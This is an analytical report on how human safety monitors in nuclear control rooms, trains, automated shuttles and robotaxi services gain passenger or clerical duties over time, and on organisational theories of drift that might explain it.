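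In June, shortly before midnight, lightning struck the switchyard at Yankee-Rowe in Massachusetts. It started a fire and cut off outside power and normal telephone lines, and the reactor shut down. Two of the five fire brigade members never went to the fire because the crew needed them to start an emergency pump; the plant had in effect relied on them for both jobs. Once the crew had stabilised the plant, the supervisor sent the safety adviser to the central alarm station to telephone the plant manager on a line that still worked.

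That errand was a reasonable choice in the circumstances, and the NRC did not report any harm from it. But it took the one person whose job was to assess the accident out of the control room to make a phone call. The regulations did little to prevent this, because they set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift but did not address whether the people on duty could carry out every task an emergency might require.

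On 31 December 1992, an electrical fault shut down both reactors at the Sequoyah plant, which share a control room. The event allows a rough comparison between crews of different sizes. According to the NRC's *Operational Challenges During a Dual-Unit Transient* (1993), Unit 1 had two reactor operators and responded normally. Unit 2 had one, and its crew departed from procedures, made errors and let the reactor cool down unnecessarily. The Unit 2 supervisor avoided an emergency procedure for adding boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, partly because it would have occupied the unit's only reactor operator. Five senior operators were also on shift, including the technical adviser. The NRC did not say that anyone misused the adviser, but a supervisor with so few operators has good reason to give the adviser other work.

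NRC analysts evaluated 17 operating events on site for the *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992), and in December 1992 the agency published concerns that advisers' other duties could interfere with assessing an accident. In October 1993 it sent plants Information Notice 93-81, which, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, alerted them to what could happen when advisers also served as fire brigade leader or communicator.

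### Why the NRC closed the issue

The NRC had meanwhile begun to study whether its minimum staffing levels were adequate, and it reported the findings in *Results of Shift Staffing Study* (1995). Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory visited seven plants that had volunteered, where they read the procedures, talked crews through two accident scenarios, walked through tasks outside the control room and interviewed staff.

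None of the seven plants used a systematic method to decide how many people a shift needed, although such methods existed. During an event, the plants frequently gave people extra tasks that no regulation required. Five put licensed operators in the fire brigade. All seven were trying to cut operating and maintenance costs, and the NRC thought this could lead to smaller staffs. However, the plants generally had more people on shift than the rules required.

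In an earlier part of the study, the researchers judged from emergency exercises that senior operators and shift supervisors were more at risk of overload than the reactor operators they directed. The NRC had encouraged plants to give the adviser's job to these same senior operators and supervisors.

The NRC nonetheless closed the matter, which it called Generic Issue 175, in 1996 without new requirements. Its staff acknowledged that events still occasionally raised doubts about staffing and the division of tasks. But they had to justify any rule in a regulatory analysis before imposing it on every plant, and they did not think they had enough evidence to do so. They would keep watching and act against individual plants where necessary.

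In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licensees replied, and all of them said their staffing would have coped with the two events of 1991. Some had added people or divided the work differently after the NRC's first notice. In the NRC's own survey, however, operators at some plants doubted that they had enough staff for certain complex events. Neither survey showed that a distracted adviser had led to damage.

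Such damage was always going to be hard to find, because serious accidents are rare and an adviser's absence leaves little trace if the crew happens to make the right diagnosis. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm before protecting a safety role may wait a very long time. But a rule for every plant would have cost money and perhaps taken people away from other safety work, and the staff could not show that it would prevent much harm.

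### Drift or redesign?

The merger of the adviser and senior operator posts was a deliberate redesign. The NRC had described the adviser's post as temporary from the start, took several years over the decision, heard a dissent and published its reasons. It may have given up too much independence, as Ebersole thought, but it did so openly. The follow-up was weak, since the staff paper that reported the strain on dual-role advisers came more than six years after the policy.

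Vermont Yankee's arrangement is harder to classify. The company adopted it knowingly and defended it to the NRC, so it did not go unnoticed. But the company judged the arrangement by how well it used the adviser's expertise, while the NRC asked who would assess the reactor during a fire.

The other extra duties look much more like drift. The Brookhaven researchers found that plants added emergency tasks one by one, with no method for checking whether the same people could do them all. Some advisers were on call even though the paperwork still placed them on shift, a clear example of a role changing in practice without its description being updated. The NRC reported only "several cases", so it is uncertain how common this was.

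### A reactor with no adviser

All operating power reactors in the United States still had a shift technical advisor in 2021, either in a separate post or in one combined with a senior operator's. Doane reports that many plants also have the adviser review whether equipment is fit for service, decide which events to report, and assess risks. These duties keep an engineer in touch with the plant, as the NRC had asked in 1986.

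NuScale, which designs small reactors, asked in 2020 to drop the safety adviser's post. It proposed to run up to twelve reactors from one control room with two senior operators and one reactor operator. An earlier plan had a crew of six, including an adviser. The NRC staff agreed in 2021 because NuScale's control room automatically tracks the most important safety functions, a job that an adviser at an older plant does by comparing separate instruments. Another reason was that the reactors need no action from operators for at least 72 hours in the accidents their designers must plan for.

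Unlike the seven plants in the 1995 study, NuScale also listed the adviser's tasks, assigned each one to somebody else, and tested three-person crews in demanding simulations. Two crews passed all the criteria. Abolishing the post openly, with an assessment, was a far better process than letting it gradually fade.

NuScale found that most of the adviser's tasks duplicated the control room supervisor's, and treated this as a reason to remove them, even though an independent check depends on duplication. The NRC staff replied, in effect, that the second senior operator could provide the check. Bley doubted it, because that person is part of the crew and can fall into the same groupthink. The staff had discounted the Halden findings because nothing bad happened in the experiments. Bley called that luck, and compared the staff's reasoning to that of NASA managers who were reassured that seals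 had only partly eroded before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost.

Bley still supported the decision for NuScale, since an operator who becomes confused about one reactor can shut it down and leave it to cool itself. His committee agreed, but its *NuScale Topical Report* (ACRS, 2021) called the change a major departure that could set a strong precedent. The committee recommended adding independent engineers to the crew while the first plant started up and worked towards full power. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computerised displays, and advised drills in which the displays partly fail in confusing ways.

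The approved staffing plan now appears among the NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, which covers a later NuScale design. NRC staff said they would judge other companies' requests case by case, based on the plant and control room design, the staffing plan, and the results of tests and task analyses. They may receive many such requests. In March 2026 the NRC finalised a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, which officials expect to make licensing faster and simpler, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Bley had urged caution over later requests to drop the adviser, particularly for plants where a crew cannot shut down a troublesome reactor and turn its attention elsewhere.

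## Do safety staff on trains, shuttles and robotaxis end up serving passengers?

Many safety monitors on trains, shuttles and robotaxis serve passengers. Unlike the safety adviser in a nuclear control room, who works only with colleagues, they share the vehicle with customers, who have questions, luggage and sometimes wheelchairs. But in most of the cases below, the company planned the passenger work from the start or openly removed the safety duty, so there is less drift than the job titles suggest.

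### Two changes on the railways

Computers have driven the trains on London's Docklands Light Railway since it opened in 1987. A staff member rides on each train, closes the doors and can drive from a panel at the front if the automation fails. The railway first called this person a train captain and later a passenger service agent.

Train captains already walked through the carriages checking tickets and answering questions while the computer drove, so the new title does not indicate drift. The post combined safety and service from the start, and the later title refers to the service work that passengers see. The two duties also compete less than they would in a test car, because the agent's most regular safety duty comes at stations, when the doors close, and nobody expects the agent to watch the track in between.

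Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London, removed a safety duty from its guards' job, leaving them to serve passengers. The guards used to check the platform, close the doors and signal to the driver that the train could leave. From 2016 Southern's parent company, Govia Thameslink Railway, gave control of the doors to drivers, who watch the platform on screens in the cab. Guards became on-board supervisors, who look after passengers and check tickets. In some circumstances a train could now run without one. The guards' union, the RMT, and the drivers' union, ASLEF, held a long series of strikes.

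The company argued that staff who no longer worked the doors would have more time for passengers, and that drivers elsewhere in Britain had worked the doors for decades. ASLEF objected that drivers would have only seconds to check crowded platforms on small screens. The RMT wanted a second person with safety training on every train for emergencies. In January 2017 the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, concluded that drivers could work the doors safely with suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion from accident data.

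The regulator and the RMT union were partly arguing about different dangers. Door accidents are common enough for accident data to be informative. The union's better argument concerned fires, derailments and drivers taken ill, which are so rare that years of ordinary departures provide little evidence about them. Even if the regulator was right about the doors, that did not answer the union's concern about evacuations.

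Southern's change was a redesign rather than drift, because the company announced it and the regulator assessed it. But a job is easier to cut later if trains can run without it, and that was much of what the RMT union feared.

### Shuttle attendants

Automated shuttles are small, slow buses that follow a fixed route. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran in the Detroit area for 13 weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It linked two residential communities with a medical centre and served about 1,500 passengers, many older or disabled. Four operators took turns on board. They had to take over when the automation failed and keep the shuttle clean, and a photograph shows one of them helping an older passenger aboard.

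Watching the road was demanding even without other duties. The shuttle braked hard without warning when it lost its satellite positioning signal, and it sometimes mistook steam from manholes for an obstacle. Once it swerved nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator from his seat, which had no backrest. The screen showing the vehicle's status was above the operator's head, so he had to look away from the road to read it.

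Helping passengers board probably did little to distract the operators, because the shuttle stayed stopped until the operator pressed a button. The operator could finish helping and then look at the road. Conversation is harder to separate from the driving. Half the passengers were intrigued by the technology, and curious passengers are likely to ask about it while the shuttle is moving.

The pilot shows no clear sign of drift. Cleaning was part of the job, the manufacturer had supplied ramps and wheelchair hooks, and 13 weeks is a short time for extra duties to build up. The operators' job combined safety and passenger work, and some passenger tasks were more compatible with watching the road than others.

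A screen could take over some of the explaining. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran studies in Germany, where the law required a safety operator aboard their vehicles. In one study, 36 people took an eight-minute shuttle ride, half with a display of the vehicle's driving data. Those with the display rated the ride as easier to use and more enjoyable, and felt more in control. The study measured passengers' experience and did not test whether the display spared the operator any questions. Zhong and colleagues also recommend an onboard information system to teach passengers about the technology.

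CAVForth, an automated bus service between Fife and Edinburgh that began carrying passengers in 2023, split the work between two people. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a "captain" in the passenger area dealt with tickets and questions. Uber divided the work in its test cars similarly after the Tempe crash. The drawback is paying two wages on a bus that would normally need one. The operator, Stagecoach, ended the service in early 2025 because too few people used it, so nobody found out whether a permanent service would have kept the captain.

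### Why a passenger is hard to refuse

Suppose a monitor has to step in once in 2,000 trips, and a rider asks a question on every second trip. The monitor will hear about a thousand questions for each failure. The rider is sitting a metre away, wants an answer now and may complain if none comes, while the next failure may not happen this year. Each answer takes a few seconds and almost always does no harm, so the monitor learns from experience that answering is safe.

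A manager sees much the same pattern, because riders notice an unhelpful attendant and may complain, but on an uneventful trip nobody notices whether the attendant was watching the road. A monitor who ignores riders to concentrate will therefore seem rude on nearly every shift, while events that show the concentration was needed will be rare.

Some passenger care prevents injuries. In Detroit, a standing passenger who was holding a support ring lost their balance and suffered minor injuries when the shuttle braked suddenly. Other passengers struggled to fasten the wheelchair hooks on their own, especially the hooks behind them. Although securing passengers is strictly a side task, an operator who gets everyone seated and strapped in before setting off may well prevent more injuries than one who only watches the road.

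That argument applies to helping with seat belts, ramps and a passenger who falls ill, but not to promoting the technology or discussing the route while the vehicle is moving. A job description that lists all of these under "passenger safety and comfort" makes the two kinds of duty hard to tell apart.

### What Tesla told its monitors to do

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. These monitors' duties were unclear at the time, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* described livestreams in which monitors gripped a handle by the seat, possibly one with emergency controls. Many riders tried to talk to the monitors, with limited success.

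Tesla's monitors seem to have mostly avoided being drawn into serving passengers, perhaps because Tesla had told them to stay quiet or because they were concentrating. It probably helped that most of the first riders were Tesla enthusiasts trying out something new, who may not have needed much from the monitor.

Six months later, Tesla was advertising a job that included a good deal of passenger work. In *AI Safety Operator* (2025), a posting for Fremont, California, the company sought someone to be "the bridge" between passengers and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driving software, which needs a person ready to take over. The operator would monitor the software and intervene when necessary, but would also greet riders, adjust routes, handle their concerns, check that the car was clean and write detailed daily reports. Uber's operators in Tempe once had a similar mix of duties.

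Tesla's safety drivers in California had a job close to an ordinary chauffeur's. Tesla told users that rides there came with a safety driver using the supervised software, according to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). Riders expect a driver to greet them and take an interest in the route, and Tesla may have started with the chauffeur's job and added the software.

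The company advertised the same job title in Austin in January 2026. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* (2026) asked for "excellent customer service" and gave the operator more data work, such as starting and stopping recording devices and reporting on the quality of each shift's data. The Fremont operator was to prioritise "passenger safety and comfort", but in the Austin version data collection came first. By June 2026 Tesla was also using the title in Chicago, where the duties listed in Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* include managing riders, collecting data and writing reports, but not monitoring the software or intervening.

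The three postings are not enough to conclude that a safety role filled up with other work until the safety duty disappeared, although their order suggests it. They cover different cities and may describe different jobs, since the person hired in Chicago might drive by hand for much of the shift. Job advertisements, like job descriptions, are also weak evidence of what anyone does in the car.

The postings show that by December 2025 Tesla was deliberately hiring people for a single job that combined watching the software with serving riders. The Austin monitors of June 2025 might have had a narrower job that later grew, but nobody outside Tesla can tell without seeing their original instructions. There is also no public sign that Tesla assessed how greeting riders affects someone who is supposed to be watching for cyclists.

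Someone inside the company would have to notice if the job changed, and one lawsuit raises doubts about whether anyone would. Javier Medrano, a former manager of Tesla's test fleet in Houston, alleges that he alone supervised 38 vehicle operators across three shifts, although Tesla's own standard was 15 per manager. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* also reports his claims that he answered a call about a crash while asleep and that human resources advised him to set his phone to "do not disturb". Tesla fired Medrano, and his allegations concern supervision, not passenger work. If they are accurate, he could hardly have known what each operator did all day.

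### From the passenger seat to no seat at all

Tesla's monitors in Austin changed position several times. From the front passenger seat, they could stop the car but not steer it. Futurism relayed a rider's account that a robotaxi halted while leaving a tight spot, and that the monitor then got out, moved to the driver's seat and drove away. The rider's video shows the sudden stop but not the change of seats.

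On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor behind the wheel, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Higher speeds would be reason enough. Electrek suspected another motive, because a stricter Texas law on driverless cars took effect on the same day, and with a supervisor at the wheel Tesla's service would count only as driver assistance. That is the outlet's inference, but it is a reminder that a company can place a monitor for legal reasons as well as to improve the monitor's chances of stepping in. (Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* has the two seats in the opposite order, which conflicts with the reports from the launch.)

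On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering a few rides with no safety monitor in the car, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) cites a rider's video showing the monitors following in separate cars.

Moving the monitors to a trailing car ended any passenger work and left them only with watching, since riders can't ask someone in another car about the route. Southern had done the reverse with its guards. The monitors could presumably pay closer attention after the move, but they may have been less able to intervene, because a person in a trailing car can't grab the wheel. It is not clear from the news reports what controls they had.

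By early June 2026, only three of the 25 vehicles on an independent tracking site still had a monitor inside, according to the Miami Herald. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. In September, Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reported that the US road safety regulator was evaluating that rollout.

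Tesla removed this safety post openly. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the January step himself, although the trailing cars got much less publicity. These reports give no sign that serving riders had gradually replaced monitoring. The more likely reason for the removal is growing confidence in the software, which according to Hurd had become better at recovering from errors that would once have forced a person to take over.

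### Who looks after the riders now?

Passengers still need attention when nobody else is in the car. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. An attendant could have checked by speaking to him. Pappas (2026), in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*, describes a less urgent problem, the mess that riders leave when no driver is there to watch them.

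Some of this work has passed to remote staff, who help stuck vehicles from an operations centre. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do, and the replies described quite different jobs.

Aurora runs driverless trucks, so its staff have no riders to look after. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the staff advise a truck when it signals for help, for instance at an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices in their workspace and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks.

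According to Motional's letter, the remote staff who help its passenger-carrying cars see only through the outside cameras and sensors, and cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Passengers therefore cannot distract them with requests, but someone else has to deal with a rider who is ill or frightened.

Tesla has the same remote operators assist both cars and passengers. The company wrote in a March 2026 letter that they respond when either the car or a rider requests help. They can talk with riders over a two-way audio link, change the car's path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla prefers candidates with experience in ride-hailing or similar work.

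Tesla's remote operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns them to it, so a rider can't simply interrupt an operator who is steering a car out of a junction. But Tesla did not explain how the queue ranks a rider's question against a request about a car stopped in a bad place, or how long a request waits when several riders call at once.

Waymo divides the work by difficulty. Its ordinary agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is occupied or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and agents do only the tasks they are certified for. A senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions. According to Waymo's letter, the team deals with the police and the rider, arranges towing and collects data for reports to regulators. Comforting a rider after a crash and finding out whether she is hurt are safety work, but collecting the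 data could usually wait.

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 40-odd, though not all of the cars will be on the road at once. The agents could not watch the fleet continuously, and Waymo insists that they don't try. An agent answers a request, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool, so most of them are not monitors. Waymo expects the car to avoid collisions by itself, so if an agent is dealing with a dirty cabin, the main effect should be that another car waits longer for advice.

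The companies' assurances make remote work sound less important to safety than it is. All seven told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, recounts that NTSB investigators found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The account doesn't link the mistake to passenger work, but it does show that an agent who misreads a scene can contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre, so it matters whether agents have time to look properly. Waymo judges its agents partly on handling time, and Motional on how quickly they connect and resolve a request. Those measures are reasonable for people who answer requests, as long as they don't lead agents to rush difficult ones.

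Where these jobs combine rider and vehicle work, they do so by design, and the letters don't describe what the jobs were like a few years earlier. Drift could still be happening within them. If riders call more often as a fleet grows while the software needs less help, a job at Tesla that began mostly as vehicle support could become mostly customer service without a change to its description. Yearly counts of requests by type would show this, but none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its remote staff step in.

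## Why do organisations give safety staff other work?

Someone who monitors a system well produces almost nothing a manager can count. When a hospital technician spots a dangerous heart rhythm early and a nurse deals with it, the ward has an ordinary evening. If the technician also answers forty calls and sets up six charts, the phone log and the files record that work. At the end of the year, her manager can see which of two technicians did more paperwork, but can rarely tell which one watched the screens better.

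Few of the managers in the cases so far seem to have wanted a weaker safety post. They gave safety staff other work in response to ordinary pressures, and most of these decisions would look like good management in any other job.

### Pressures on a quiet post

Better automation makes the person monitoring it look idle. In one week of March 2017, Uber's test cars averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions on a loop in Tempe, according to figures that CityLab cited. At an assumed 20 mph, that is a takeover about every two minutes, which made the need for an operator obvious. About a year later, a former Tempe operator said he could go an hour or two without taking over. The comparison is rough because it relies on a single week's average and one man's recollection, but it suggests that the visible part of the job had shrunk by a factor of thirty or more.

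The driver still had just as much watching to do, because the car could fail at any minute of those two hours, and the watching had probably become harder. J. Christian Gerdes, who tests automated cars at Stanford, told CityLab that older systems were in some ways safer because they had problems often enough to keep drivers ready.

Safety staff are also already on site and paid. If a ward needs someone to cover the phone in the evenings, hiring a secretary costs money and takes several weeks, while asking the monitoring technician takes a minute and adds nothing to the wage bill. The extra work slightly raises the chance of a missed alarm, but that risk doesn't appear in any department's budget.

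Staffing rules can strengthen this pressure. Regulators often set the number of people on a shift without checking whether those people can do all their tasks at once, as the NRC did at nuclear plants. An employer who can't cut a required post can still save money by giving the person in that post part of someone else's job.

Small duties can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose that in each hour the technician spends four minutes on the phone, five on charts, three on supply orders and three on a log. Each request probably came from a different person, who could truthfully say it would take only a few minutes. Together, the tasks take a quarter of her time. To notice this, someone has to keep a list of her duties and have a reason to review it. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was poorly placed to do so because it had no formal safety plan or standard operating procedure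 at the time of the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB.

Monitors may welcome the extra work. Watching is dull, and it gives an ambitious person little to show at an appraisal. According to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees, one of Uber's lead safety drivers emailed the head of ATG a long list of grievances a few days before the Tempe crash. A former Uber engineer said that drivers felt underused, driving in circles and giving feedback that changed nothing. The drivers also objected to working alone, so they were not asking for more to do behind the wheel. But people who feel underused may well accept data work gladly, because it brings them closer to the engineers.

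Uber then changed the job in line with that wish. Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that the company laid off about 100 operators and planned to hire about 55 "mission specialists". It expected the specialists to give developers more technical feedback. This did not necessarily weaken monitoring, since only the specialist who wasn't driving did the tagging.

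### What an empty seat saves

In 2017 Uber removed the second operator from its test cars. Keeping that operator would have cost roughly $4.8 million a year. The fleet drove 84,000 miles a week, which takes 4,200 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. At $22 an hour, the middle of the reported pay range, a second operator for those hours would have cost about $92,000 a week. This is an illustrative estimate and doesn't come from Uber's accounts.

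An estimate of the second operator's cost that counts only driving time is probably too low, because operators also earned wages during briefings, breaks and debriefs. CityLab put the number of operators at about 400 in March 2018. Giving each of them a full-time partner at the same wage would have cost about $18 million a year before benefits. Business Insider's sources put annual spending at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group at $600 million, and others put it closer to $1 billion. Even at the lower figure, the second operator would have cost only about 1 to 3 percent of the budget.

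Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor in its move to single operators. An unnamed source quoted by Route Fifty said that the company had presented the move as a step towards having no operators, but had also admitted that it was a cost-cutting measure.

An interview from before the crash may reconcile the two accounts. Uber's spokeswoman Sarah Abboud told WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station, that the company was building cars every day and wanted to make better use of the operators it had, "rather than hiring on a ton more". New operators needed three weeks of training, whereas with one person per car the same staff could run up to twice as many cars straight away. Uber could therefore say that it was not trying to cut its wage bill, even though its employees could see that the change avoided a much bigger one.

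On this reading, the second operator was expensive mainly because Uber wanted so many miles. Robbie Miller, the manager who warned executives five days before the crash, suspected that Uber could cut the fleet by 85 percent without slowing development, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*. If mileage fell in proportion, two-person crews would have needed 1,260 operator hours a week, less than a third of what the full fleet needed with one person per car. Miller may have been wrong about the pace of development, but his cut would have saved several times the hours needed to put a second operator in each remaining car.

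### Rewarding the task that can be counted

Time is part of the problem, but managers also reward some tasks more than others. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. They wanted partly to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well.

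A much simplified version shows the mechanism. A monitor divides each hour between *w* minutes of watching and 60 − *w* minutes of tagging. Her employer can count tags but can't observe how well she watches, so it pays a reward *b* for each minute's worth of tags. She also cares about watching, out of conscience or fear of a crash, though each extra minute matters less to her when she is already watching for most of the hour. If 60 ln(*w*) represents that concern, she chooses *w* to maximise

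60 ln(*w*) + *b*(60 − *w*)

The maximum is where 60/*w* = *b*, so *w* = 60/*b*. When *b* is 1 or less, she watches for the full hour. At 1.5 she watches for 40 minutes, at 2 for 30 and at 3 for 20. The units are arbitrary, so the only meaningful result is that she watches less as *b* rises. This happens even though her conscience stays the same and her employer has never told her to watch less.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if an employee doesn't mind which task she works on, any reward for the measurable task draws all her effort to it. The employer then does better to pay a fixed wage and ask for the division of effort it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the tasks that are hard to measure in one job and the easily measured ones in another. Uber's original crew came close to this, with one person watching the road and the other producing notes.

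The model doesn't fit the Uber operators' pay well, since they don't seem to have been paid per tag or per mile. Business Insider did report bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, but Uber said that only a few people could earn them and that it had since stopped offering them.

Miles driven could still influence employees even if they didn't affect pay. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", mainly the distance a car drove without human help. Business Insider explained that if managers focus too much on that figure, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should. This conflict is worse than the one in the model, where tagging only takes time away from watching, because here operators lower the figure when they do their job by taking control.

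The result also depends on the two tasks competing. Uber's two-person crews, for example, ideally called out pedestrians, and a reward for doing so would probably improve the watching. An employer therefore has to know whether a duty competes with watching before deciding to reward it.

### Four theories of drift

These pressures and incentives act on one post at a time. Several researchers have tried to explain how whole organisations become less safe without anyone choosing it, and their theories lead to different expectations about safety posts.

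Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, more work than staff will accept, and unsafe work. People keep trying small variations in how they work. Pressure from managers to be efficient and people's own efforts to save energy both move the work towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it going.

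Rasmussen thought that when one layer of protection fails in a system with several, nothing visible happens, so people don't notice that they have less protection than before. He expected such defences to "degenerate systematically" under constant cost pressure. A monitor is often one of these layers. Whether she can safely take on a side task depends on the state of the other layers, which the manager who assigns the task may know nothing about.

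Something like this happened at ATG. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, several of its engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They argued that sudden moves were themselves dangerous and that the safety driver would already have taken over if a threat was real. A few weeks later they restored some swerving but not the hard braking. The engineers were relying more on the driver's attention just after she had lost her partner and taken on the tagging. One engineer told Business Insider that groups within ATG did not know what the others were doing.

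Rasmussen's own example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traced the accident to decisions about ship design, cargo, passengers, schedules and harbours, made by people who were each trying to save money in their own area. The British public inquiry also described a conflict between two duties. The officer in charge of loading had to make sure the doors were shut, but officers also understood that he should be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. They had come to treat the first duty as checking that a crewman was in place to close the doors.

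Scott Snook put less weight on money. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he studied how two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called what went wrong "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. In quiet periods each unit finds the official rules clumsy and adopts habits that suit its own work, while assuming that the other units still follow the rules. This works until the units suddenly have to coordinate closely. Controllers aboard a radar plane were supposed to switch helicopters entering the no-fly zone to a different controller and radio frequency. In practice the helicopters stayed on the old frequency, so the fighter pilots could not hear them.

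If Snook is right, a safety post will change most when little is happening, even if nobody is trying to save money, and colleagues will keep relying on its written description. This fits well with the case of the nuclear safety advisers who were on call while their plants' licence documents listed them as on shift.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains why such a change can seem reasonable to the people involved. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in its booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage and found grounds for accepting it, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

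A side task could become normal in the same way. After the technician had spent a hundred uneventful evenings on the phone, she and her manager would feel they had good evidence that the arrangement was safe, and they would defend it sincerely. Miller met a similar attitude at Uber. According to Packt, when he urged colleagues to investigate an incident, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time".

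An organisation needs production to pay for protection, but it gets constant, clear information about production and hears about protection mostly when it fails. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), James Reason described how managers gradually trade protection for output during a long spell without accidents, restore some of it when an accident frightens them, and then start trading it away again. This suggests that safety staff will collect side tasks in quiet years and lose them after a disaster. Uber's operators lost theirs after the Tempe crash, at least while in the driver's seat.

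Andrew Rae and David Provan's *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019) gives a reason to doubt the second half of that cycle. It distinguishes activities done in the name of safety from whatever prevents harm. Organisations need to show regulators, customers and themselves that they are safe, and the forms, audits and reports this requires can take a lot of effort whether or not they protect anyone. In a related study, Provan, Rae and Sidney Dekker observed safety professionals at work and found that they spent much of their time on this kind of activity.

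An accident may add side tasks as well as remove them. A company might respond to a missed alarm by having its monitors fill in an hourly checklist to prove that they are watching. A monitor would find this harder to refuse than answering the phone because it is presented as a safety measure, but she still has to look away from the screen to complete it.

### Is drift only a story told afterwards?

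All of these theories draw heavily on studies of accidents, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the steps that led to it and call them drift, while ignoring the changes that made no difference or made things better.

In his paper, Rasmussen argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear control rooms, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. By the same reasoning, it is equally easy to find a gap between the written job and the real one. The existence of such a gap before a crash is therefore weak evidence of what caused it, unless one knows how common such gaps are elsewhere.

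His theory can also explain cases that seem to contradict it. Cost pressure would explain why one post gains side tasks, and a safety campaign pushing back could explain why another doesn't. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduced the drift he described, which shows that his forces are enough to produce it. But the modellers built those forces in, so the simulation can't show how strong they are in a real company.

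For Uber, at least, some of the evidence predates the crash. Abboud had explained the staffing change on the radio, and both Miller and the lead safety driver had put their warnings in writing. But this evidence may have drawn attention only because of the crash, since reporters rarely look for worried emails at companies whose cars haven't killed anyone.

A fair test would start with a large group of safety posts, chosen without regard to accidents, and record what their holders do every year. Some results would count against the theories:

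- Posts under heavy cost pressure gain side tasks no faster than posts under little pressure. This would be bad for Rasmussen.
- Written and actual duties diverge just as much where units constantly have to coordinate as where they seldom do. Snook's account would then have the wrong cause.
- After years of uneventful shifts, staff still treat a side task as an exception that needs fresh approval each time, contrary to what Vaughan's work suggests.
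- Side tasks neither build up during long periods without accidents nor fall after one, as Reason's cycle requires.

If safety posts lost side tasks about as often as they gained them, there would be good reason to doubt that they drift in one direction.

The cases so far are good evidence that pressure on a safety post matters, but much weaker evidence that posts usually change too slowly for anyone to notice. Most US nuclear plants were slow to merge the safety adviser's post with another, even though the NRC encouraged it, and the cost-cutting plants in the NRC's staffing study generally kept more people on shift than required. Neither fact fits a steady slide towards the minimum. At Uber, the pressure to accumulate miles is well documented, but the largest change to the operator's job took about two months and followed an open decision.

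A hospital could run a small version of the test without waiting for an accident. It already has dated job descriptions and rosters for its heart-monitor technicians. It would also need someone to sit beside them for a few evenings each year and write down what they do, because their duties may change before their job descriptions do.

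## Does other work make a monitor less able to intervene?

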